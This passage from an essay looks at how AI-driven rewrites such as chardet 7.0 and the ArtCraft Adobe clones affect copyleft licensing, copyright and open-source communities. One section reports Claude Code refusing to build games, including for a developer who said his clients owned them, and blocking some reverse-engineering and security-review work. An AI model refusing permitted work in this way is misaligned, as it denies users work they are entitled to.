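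American law gives her view some support. Rights in a name come from using it, and in Planetary Motion v. Techsplosion (2001) a federal appeals court held that distributing free software under the GPL can count as use, so Pilgrim may once have had rights in the name. But courts generally presume that an owner has abandoned a trademark after three years without use, and Blanchard has published under the name since 2012. "Chardet" is also little more than a short description of what the program does, so anyone would find it hard to protect.

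Ronacher, who calls version 7.0 a new ship that only carries the old name, suggests that the case may be a reason for authors to hold on to trademarks rather than rely on licences. This can work for an owner who is still active. In 2006 Mozilla objected to Debian using the name Firefox for a browser it had modified without Mozilla's approval, and Debian distributed the browser as Iceweasel for the next ten years. Pilgrim would have had to keep using the name, or supervise somebody who did, throughout his absence. Even then, a trademark could only have made Blanchard publish the rewrite under another name, such as detectchar, and could not have kept it under the LGPL.

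UNIX was a trademark too. Its owner, Unix System Laboratories, demanded that BSDi stop advertising the telephone number 1-800-ITS-UNIX, then sued the company in 1992. Stallman had avoided that kind of complaint by calling his system GNU.

### What other projects did

Because version 7.0 arrived as an update, people who had no part in the dispute had to decide what to do about it. *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* (Feldroy, 2026) describes one such decision. Feldroy maintains Cookiecutter, which creates new software projects from templates, and binaryornot, a library that Cookiecutter depends on. binaryornot accepted only chardet versions below 7, which led to a warning in Cookiecutter. Feldroy was eager to try the rewrite and saw valid arguments on both sides, but replaced chardet with a small classifier so that users wouldn't have to worry about licences. The classifier made mistakes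 in its first release, and Feldroy had to add further checks.

Fedora, a Linux distribution, has stayed on the old version. On 5 March Beasley (2026) raised the matter on its legal mailing list and said he could keep the package at 6.0.0 for quite a while. Fontana replied that Fedora typically doesn't second-guess a project that changes its own licence, but would probably be warier of a fork that did so. Keeping the name therefore helped Blanchard, because it made version 7.0 an update to the existing project rather than a fork. Fontana later told the list that he thought version 7.0 need not carry the LGPL, but Fedora did not upgrade.

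In early September, Fedora Packages still listed chardet 6.0.0 for Fedora 44, Fedora 45 and the development version, and 5.2.0 for Fedora 43. Anyone who upgraded from Fedora 43 to 44 therefore got the slow version 6 instead of the rewrite.

The Yocto Project has refused version 7 more than once. In May one of its developers, Alexander Kanavin, restricted its automatic version check to 6.x releases because of the dispute, and noted that Debian and Fedora were "steering clear of 7.x". When Anavi proposed 7.4.3 in July, a reviewer pointed to the controversial licence change and doubted that anything had changed since the previous refusal. Anavi replied that he hadn't realised the controversy was so big. He knew the licence had changed, because Yocto's build files record each package's licence and a checksum of its text, and he had to edit both.

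Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, had dealt with chardet's licence years earlier. A member of its management committee explained in Apache Liminal's *Migrate to the next version of Python `requests` when released* that Apache projects should not release software with a mandatory LGPL dependency, and that requests required chardet. Airflow's developers helped write and test the 2021 change to requests. In March 2026 one of them noted that chardet would become usable again if the new licence held up, but saw no need to act. Requests has accepted chardet 7 since that month but still doesn't install chardet by default.

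Kladaric reports that an NVIDIA employee, speaking personally, doubted that the company's lawyers would approve version 7.0 for any use. Kladaric himself says that no company with a functioning legal team will use it. That is hard to believe, since version 7.4.3 had overtaken 5.2.0 in downloads by July.

Distribution packagers decide on each major upgrade by hand, and those at Fedora, Debian and Yocto held off on upgrading. pip selects packages by name and version number, and chardet 7.4.3 became the most downloaded release there. This contrast supports Kladaric's claim about the value of the name, although distributions are also more careful about licences than most developers.

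### What a new name would have changed

If the rewrite had been released under a new name, nobody would have received the MIT version through a routine update, and Feldroy, Beasley and Kanavin would have had nothing to decide. The old library would also have kept the chardet name on PyPI. Now anyone who wants to continue the LGPL version has to choose a new name and persuade projects to switch, which Blanchard thought was too much to take on for his own rewrite.

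Changing the name would not have resolved the copyright dispute. Pilgrim's argument about exposure and the questions about the compatibility code apply equally to detectchar. People who think AI rewrites threaten copyleft in general would have objected to the rewrite under any name.

If Blanchard had moved to detectchar, the contributors would have been better off, but perhaps not by much. They would have kept a project under its old name and licence, as the contributors to GNU coreutils did when uutils appeared. However, GNU coreutils has more than one maintainer, whereas Blanchard was the only active maintainer of chardet. If nobody had replaced him, the old chardet would have stopped improving, and its users would gradually have left.

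## What changes when rewriting takes days

Stallman expected GNU to take about two years, and after six it still lacked a kernel. Claude wrote chardet 7.0 in five days. In the essay he published as antirez, Sanfilippo says the speed-up from AI doesn't fundamentally change the process of rewriting. Comparing the two projects exaggerates the speed-up, because GNU's programmers were writing a whole operating system and version 7.0 has only about 4,000 lines. But Blanchard thought that even this small program would have taken him months without Claude, and few people will work for months just to avoid a licence they dislike.

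### Speed and fairness

Whether a rewrite infringes copyright doesn't depend on how long it took. Davidian wrote NEC's replacement microcode in 15 days, and Stallman replaced the last of Gosling's code in about a week and a half. Working more slowly wouldn't have made either program more lawful. In Feist v. Rural, a 1991 case about telephone directories, the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright. Nor does a rewriter who copies nothing protected have to put in any particular amount of effort.

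GNU would have been just as right if it had taken little work. If Stallman had had a machine in 1984 that could write GNU in a week, UNIX users would have got their freedom years earlier, and by his own reasoning that would have been better. Chardet contributors who relied on the LGPL would also have much the same complaint if Blanchard had spent three years replacing their work by hand.

Speed affects how much warning other people get. Stallman announced GNU in 1983, so AT&T had years to object, cut its prices or change its licence. chardet's contributors had at most five days, though Blanchard could have published a draft and waited.

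Hong agrees with Sanfilippo that speed is irrelevant, but uses the point to defend the opposite conclusion. He writes that people who take from the commons owe something back, whether a rewrite takes "five years or five days".

However, the case for allowing an act can change even if the act doesn't. Stallman argued in *The GNU Manifesto* that copyright did little harm when only a printing press could copy books cheaply, because it didn't obstruct most readers. Once people could easily copy programs for their neighbours, the same restriction affected everyone. If easy copying can make an old restriction unfair, easy rewriting might do the same to an old freedom. To rule this out, Sanfilippo has to show not only that a rewriter does the same thing today as in 1984, but that the freedom still does more good than harm now that so many people can use it.

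### What the cost of rewriting protected

Ronacher writes that copyleft has always depended on friction, meaning the effort of doing without the copyleft code, as well as on copyright. In the late 1980s NeXT, Steve Jobs's computer company, extended GNU's C compiler to compile Objective-C and wanted to keep the extension closed. The Free Software Foundation told NeXT that the GPL did not allow this. NeXT was free to write a whole compiler of its own, but the huge amount of work discouraged it, and it released the extension as free software instead.

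Ronacher has started to write a replacement for Readline because of its GPL licence. GNU's strategy for Readline depended on developers having no easy alternative. libedit had already made that less true, and AI makes it less true for almost any library.

The company with the closed email archive can compare the costs. It will save money by rewriting a copyleft library if

*R* + *nU* < *C*

where *R* is the cost of writing the replacement, *U* is the cost of maintaining it for a year, *n* is the number of years the company needs it, and *C* is the cost of complying with the licence, including any sales it would lose. Suppose that compliance would cost $150,000 over five years:

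| How the company replaces the library | Writing it | Five years' upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| With AI | $2,000 | $100,000 | $102,000 |
| With AI, but the library needs twice the upkeep | $2,000 | $200,000 | $202,000 |

The company complies in the first case and rewrites in the second. It complies again in the third, even though writing the new library costs almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show that cheap rewriting threatens copyleft most where a program needs little maintenance. An encoding detector needs less maintenance than an operating system.

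Some businesses depend on this calculation. The owners of MySQL, a database, and Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, offer their software under copyleft licences and sell separate licences to companies that want to keep their products closed-source. They can't charge much more for those separate licences than a customer would spend writing and maintaining a replacement.

Bruce Perens drew the broadest conclusion when he told The Register that the economics of software development were "dead, gone, over, kaput", a remark Hong quotes. According to *L’économie du logiciel est-elle morte*, a post on the French site LinuxFr, he raised the alarm after his own experiments were as convincing as chardet. Perens is right to be alarmed about *R*. A company that has spent years on a program can no longer assume that a competitor would need years to match it. But his remark leaves out the costs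 of fixing software, supporting it and earning people's trust in it.

### Who maintains the rewrite

On 7 March 2026 the Linux developer Christian Brauner told the kernel's mailing list that he found the chardet affair worrying, and asked for reassurance that the community's representatives were watching it. Hansen (2026) replied in *LLM based rewrites* that someone who rewrote the kernel with AI and released it under a permissive licence would have an enormous program and "effectively zero people to work on it". Linux has survived many attempts to split it, and Hansen doubted that a new licence alone would draw developers away.

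His argument is convincing for Linux, where thousands of people write drivers, fix security holes and review one another's work. It is much less convincing for a small copyleft library with only one maintainer, because little protects the project if that maintainer replaces it with a rewrite. Blanchard was the only active maintainer of the old chardet, and when he went on to maintain the new one, the original was left with none.

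Blanchard also hoped that the MIT licence would bring in more contributors. Youssuff's *AI Code is Hollowing Out Open Source* reproduces a reply in which Blanchard wrote that he had wanted chardet to be more than a "one-man shop". A GitHub user called Ratfink answered that the project had just eradicated every human's past contributions, and asked why anyone would start contributing now. A licence can attract some people while the way a project adopted it puts off others. Ratfink's question also applies to projects that have never used AI, because contributors can no longer assume that replacing the code would be too much trouble.

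AI may also make software easier to maintain. Sanfilippo expects it to turn barely maintained libraries into manageable projects, and to make a volunteer's four hours at the weekend ten times as productive in the right hands. He gives no measurements, though Blanchard reached version 7.7.0 within eight months and credited Claude with some of the changes. Even Hansen wondered whether a rewritten kernel might attract people by being easier for AI to maintain. Hansen's argument assumes that large programs need large communities, and AI could make that less true.

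Sanfilippo replies to worries about cheap rewriting mainly with an argument about power. He writes that big corporations could always afford to copy other people's systems and give the copies away until they had won the market, and that AI now lets small groups do the same to them. He has a point about copyleft's past, because the cost of rewriting a library never protected it from a company with enough programmers to do the work. But AI also makes rewriting cheaper for large companies, and they still have the customers, advertising and computing power. A small group may be able to write a rival to a famous product but not to sell it. Whether power shifts as Sanfilippo expects depends on whether small groups can produce replacements that people will use.

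### AI clones of Adobe's programs

If AI can also rewrite proprietary software as free software, copyleft's losses may come with the kind of gains GNU's admirers wanted. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* goes further, saying AI effectively makes copyright protection moot for commercial software too. Its main evidence is ArtCraft.

In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, ArtCraft's chief executive, released free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. He made them with Claude Opus 5.5. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, reports that Adobe's cancellation fees frustrated Thomas. ArtCraft has since added programs for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and computer-aided design.

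ArtCraft resembles GNU in ways that chardet doesn't. It replaces Adobe's proprietary software with programs that have their own names, such as PhotoCraft, and offers their source code to everyone. Thomas calls them clean-room replacements, and Adobe doesn't publish the source code of the originals. Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) compares the project to Robin Hood and calls it worth cheering even for people who hate AI. But Thomas chose the MIT and Apache licences, which let anyone, including Adobe, sell an improved version as a closed product, something Stallman ruled out for GNU from the start.

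The replacements are far from finished. Tedium found them small and fast, but the colour pickers were rough, and the page-layout program didn't detect the computer's fonts until it was updated. Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tested the programs and concluded that most professionals could not yet switch. PhotoCraft could handle basic and moderate image editing, and the Illustrator replacement was good enough for ordinary drawings. The replacements for After Effects and InDesign had many familiar commands but failed at central parts of professional work.

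Popular AI also explains why counting features is misleading. A program may display a Photoshop file correctly but lose information that a designer needs to edit it later. ArtCraft's developers once emphasised how many of Photoshop's features PhotoCraft had. They now give a separate estimate of its readiness for real work, which is only about 45%.

Thomas predicted roughly complete parity with Adobe within a month, according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). He later said on Hacker News, a technology forum, that the project was not "anywhere close to ready". According to the project's own plan, PhotoCraft needs another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours to reach full parity. If an agent-hour is an hour's work by one AI agent, ten agents running nonstop would finish in 10 to 17 days. That would be very fast for a program as large as Photoshop, but the project has already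 missed one forecast.

Photoshop is also harder to replace piece by piece than UNIX was. GNU's tools were useful one at a time, but a designer who receives a client's Photoshop file needs one program that supports every feature the file uses.

Walled Culture expects lawsuits over how closely the clones follow Adobe's functions and screens. ArtCraft would have some good precedents, such as Lotus v. Borland (1995), in which a federal appeals court held that copyright did not cover a spreadsheet program's menu commands. Patents could be more dangerous, because they cover a method even if the rewriter invented it independently.

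### Anthropic's limits on cloning

In late October 2026, developers began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was refusing to work on their games. Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, confirmed on 30 October that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions for when it runs on Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reproduces his statement. The added sentences steer Claude away from recreating somebody else's specific game, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to infringe intellectual property. Original games and games in an established genre were supposed to be unaffected.

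The rule affected some people who said they had permission. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Claude kept working on the projects after the rule reportedly took effect, and refused only once the developer asked it to check whether the rule applied to them. By 5 November, Anthropic had changed the rule so that Claude offers to build an original game in the same genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*.

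There is less evidence of a wider ban on reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that users had such requests blocked. One of them, Jarred Walton, was checking his own software in development and could continue after switching to the older Opus 4.8. Osmani's statement mentions only games. Constantin adds that Claude's separate cybersecurity safeguards had flagged other developers' work, including a security review of a developer's own game.

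Walled Culture sees these limits as an early sign that AI companies will try to stop people from cloning software in general. That may be right, but games are a special case because copyright protects their characters, artwork and music, and an encoding detector has nothing comparable. In 2012, a federal judge ruled that a clone of Tetris infringed because it copied the original's look.

If AI companies forbade reverse engineering, they would protect proprietary programs more than copyleft ones. An agent has to investigate a closed program to find out what it does, and the company can refuse requests to do that. A copyleft program's licence lets the agent read the source, and a request to write something similar looks like ordinary programming. Walled Culture predicts that people who are refused will switch to open-weight models, which they can run themselves. That would weaken the limits,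 though the best open-weight models are some months behind.

### Public source and public tests

Ronacher thinks that anyone can now "trivially" rewrite copyleft code because it is in the open, with or without tests. chardet fits his description, but Git doesn't yet. Git is under the GPL, and its public source and extensive public test suite make a rewrite easier, but rewriting such a large program is still a lot of work. AI agents have written a version of it in Rust, called *Grit*, whose developer says that nobody is claiming it is usable yet. He reports less than 1.8% similarity to the original and broadly agrees with Sanfilippo.

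The chardet rewrite suggests that tests and prior knowledge of a program's design help most. Claude wrote the detection engine without opening the old engine's files, so having the source at hand was not essential. It did have chardet's test files, each with a known correct answer. With such files, an agent can write a function, run the tests, see which fail and try again, thousands of times if necessary, without asking anybody whether the output is right. Claude had also learned a good deal about chardet's design in training. It could not have learned Photoshop's design in the same way, because Adobe keeps the source private.

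Someone who wants to clone a closed program can make tests by feeding it inputs and recording what it does. Doing this by hand for Photoshop would take enormous effort because it has so many tools, settings and combinations of them. Walled Culture describes a tool called REA that lets an AI agent inspect a finished program without its source, explain how a feature works and build a version of it. Such tools should narrow the gap in difficulty between cloning closed programs and copyleft ones. But they can't inspect a program that runs only on its owner's servers, and many proprietary licences, unlike copyleft ones, forbid reverse engineering.

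AI helps free proprietary software, but for now copyleft programs of the same size are easier targets. GNU's programmers faced the opposite situation, because AT&T kept the UNIX source secret while GNU's own programs were open to everyone. Although GNU's tools were easy to study, for decades nobody found it worthwhile to rewrite most of them under looser terms, because doing so took too much work.

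### Whether anyone could copyleft an AI rewrite

If Thomas had also followed GNU in putting PhotoCraft under the GPL, a company might still have been able to ignore the licence's conditions. If nobody owns the copyright in an AI-written program, nobody needs permission to copy it.

GNU never had this problem because people wrote its code. For many GNU programs, contributors also assigned their copyright to the Free Software Foundation. The Foundation gave them a broad licence to keep using their own work and promised to distribute the code only on terms that let everyone share it. It also asked employers to sign away any claim to what their staff had written. Having a single owner made the GPL easier to enforce. In 2008 the Foundation sued the network company Cisco to enforce it over GNU programs in Cisco's routers, and Cisco settled the following year.

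Some GNU projects have since relaxed the requirement, including the GCC compiler in 2021. But the Foundation gave contributors a written promise about the project's future. chardet's contributors kept their own copyrights and had no such promise from Blanchard.

A programmer who has Claude write a program may have no copyright to assign. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that American copyright requires a human author, and that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the result. The Office compares prompts to instructions that "convey unprotectible ideas", in a passage that Youssuff quotes. A user who revises a prompt fifty times gets more results to choose from, but the system still determines how each one expresses the idea.

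Under the report, people who put their own writing or drawing into the system also keep the copyright in whatever part of it remains recognisable in the output. They can also own the changes they make to the output, or a creative selection and arrangement of it. The Office had already applied the rule on selection and arrangement to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) explains that the comic's author got copyright in the text and the arrangement but not in the images.

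Mills's headline refers to Thaler v. Perlmutter, which the Supreme Court declined to hear on 2 March 2026, the day chardet 7.0.0 came out. Stephen Thaler had applied for copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that the law requires a human author. The Supreme Court's refusal leaves that ruling in place but doesn't endorse it. The case is of limited help to programmers because Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the judges did not have to decide how much copyright requires.

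Jason Allen's lawsuit, filed in Colorado in 2024, raises that question directly. Allen says he entered at least 624 prompts to produce a prize-winning picture, which he then edited. The Office refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to the AI-generated parts. Companies were still treating the matter as unsettled in July 2026, when Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reported that they were documenting their engineers' contributions and relying more on trade secrets.

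Most of Blanchard's contribution to version 7.0 is not copyrightable by the Office's standard. He wrote the requirements himself, but he cannot own the idea of a fast detector without very large tables in its source. His best claim may be to material that he wrote for the old chardet and directed Claude to use, such as his classification of encodings by era. If so, the part of the rewrite with the clearest human author comes from the original. Even that claim would cover only his selection, not the facts in it.

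Youssuff thinks Blanchard's kind of review adds nothing to a programmer's ownership. He says that if an AI writes 1,000 lines and a programmer changes ten, the programmer owns only those ten. He compares approving the rest to choosing among photographs taken by a monkey. This fairly describes the Office's position on testing and approving code, but he overstates it by saying the Office has declared all output from language models uncopyrightable. A programmer who outlines a program and has Claude fill in the functions may own the structure. One who combines many generated pieces in an original way may own the arrangement, though a company could still copy a single piece. Ronacher thinks it's possible, but probably not very likely, that a court will put all AI-generated code in the public domain.

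Other countries may decide differently. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised a man's copyright in a picture he had made with an image generator, because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices. British law gives some protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, though the government has consulted on removing it. A copyleft project distributes its code everywhere, so it can't rely on the law of the most favourable country.

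Uncertainty about ownership hurts copyleft more than other kinds of licence. The owner of a closed program can keep the source secret and bind customers by contract. A permissive licence sets so few conditions that a project loses little if they can't be enforced, and Blanchard dropped even the notice requirement when he moved to 0BSD. A copyleft project publishes its source and depends on copyright to stop people from closing it. A programmer using Claude can release a free replacement for a program, as GNU did for UNIX, but may therefore be unable to keep other people's versions of it free.

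Human work can gradually repair this. Suppose an AI writes a 10,000-line replacement for a closed program, and over five years volunteers rewrite 3,000 of those lines by hand. A company that wants the whole current version then needs the volunteers' permission, and separating out their lines may be more trouble than complying with the GPL. The company could still take the first release and ignore the license.

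### Asahi Linux changes its licence

Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's recent Macs, responded to AI rewriting by adopting copyleft. Its *Copyright policy* had favoured the MIT licence so that other projects could reuse its work. In November 2026 the project announced that it would move all its code to version 2 or later of the GPL. It said outsiders had tried to take over its work and make money from Linux on Macs. According to the announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), some of them published unfinished code from developers' personal copies without credit, or had it "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance to obfuscate its origin".

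The developers' claim that the MIT licence explicitly allows this is only partly true. Removing the MIT notices breaches the licence, and an AI paraphrase that keeps the code's original structure may still be a derivative work.

The GPL will help against a company that copies Asahi's code, with or without superficial changes, but not against a rewrite that takes only ideas. The old versions also remain available under MIT. Still, Asahi is better placed than most projects to use copyleft in this way because it doesn't accept AI-generated contributions, so human authors own its code.

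Asahi changed its licence because companies and AI users took advantage of MIT, but the change also affects free projects that hadn't done so. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) explains that Asahi had chosen MIT partly to work with the BSD systems, which also use permissive licences. OpenBSD depends on m1n1, Asahi's program for starting Linux and other systems on a Mac, and some BSD developers have criticised the move. The BSD systems could keep using m1n1 as a separate program under the GPL. Copying new driver code into their own kernels is harder, because anyone who sold a closed product based on the result would have to follow the GPL.

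Linuxiac compares the decision to one made by Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems. Wine moved from MIT to the LGPL in 2002 after companies made closed versions of it. Copyleft suited that problem well because the companies were using Wine's own code. Asahi faces the same problem, but any copyleft licence can do less as independent replacements become easier to write.

### Withholding tests and licensing specifications

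A project can also make its software harder to rewrite by keeping its tests private. SQLite, a database whose source code is in the public domain, has long kept its most thorough test suite proprietary and sold access to it. If other projects did the same, volunteers would have no good way to check their patches, and the distributions that package the program could not confirm that it works. Private tests also offer limited protection, because a rewriter can run the original program on thousands of inputs and record the outputs. Claude did this with older versions of chardet.

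Hong prefers to keep tests public and put conditions on their use. He thinks AI has moved a program's essential content from its source code to its specification, and proposes a specification copyleft that would cover test suites and interface descriptions. He bases this partly on the mistaken belief that Blanchard worked only from chardet's tests and interface, but the proposal doesn't depend on that, since the tests plainly helped.

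Copyright would support only part of the idea. Written specifications and test programs are literary works, so their owner can require anyone who distributes copies or modified versions to do so under copyleft terms. But a program written from a specification normally takes only its ideas, which anyone may use under Baker v. Selden.

The owner of a test suite might try to get around this through its licence. An agent has to copy the suite to run it, so the licence could permit that copying only if the resulting program is under copyleft. American courts would probably not treat breaking that condition as copyright infringement. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), a case about software that played an online game automatically, a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns one of the owner's exclusive rights. Choosing the licence for an independent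 program isn't one of them. The owner might still sue for breach of contract, but only if the rewriter had agreed to the terms, and the rewriter could avoid them by writing new tests.

Hong could ask legislators for a stronger right, but free software would be among the first things it harmed. In 1989 Stallman helped found the League for Programming Freedom, which campaigned against attempts by Apple and Lotus to control the look and commands of their programs through copyright. AT&T owned the copyright in the UNIX manuals, which described every command that GNU's volunteers set out to duplicate. If the owner of a specification had been able to set the licence for any program written from it, AT&T could have set GNU's licence.
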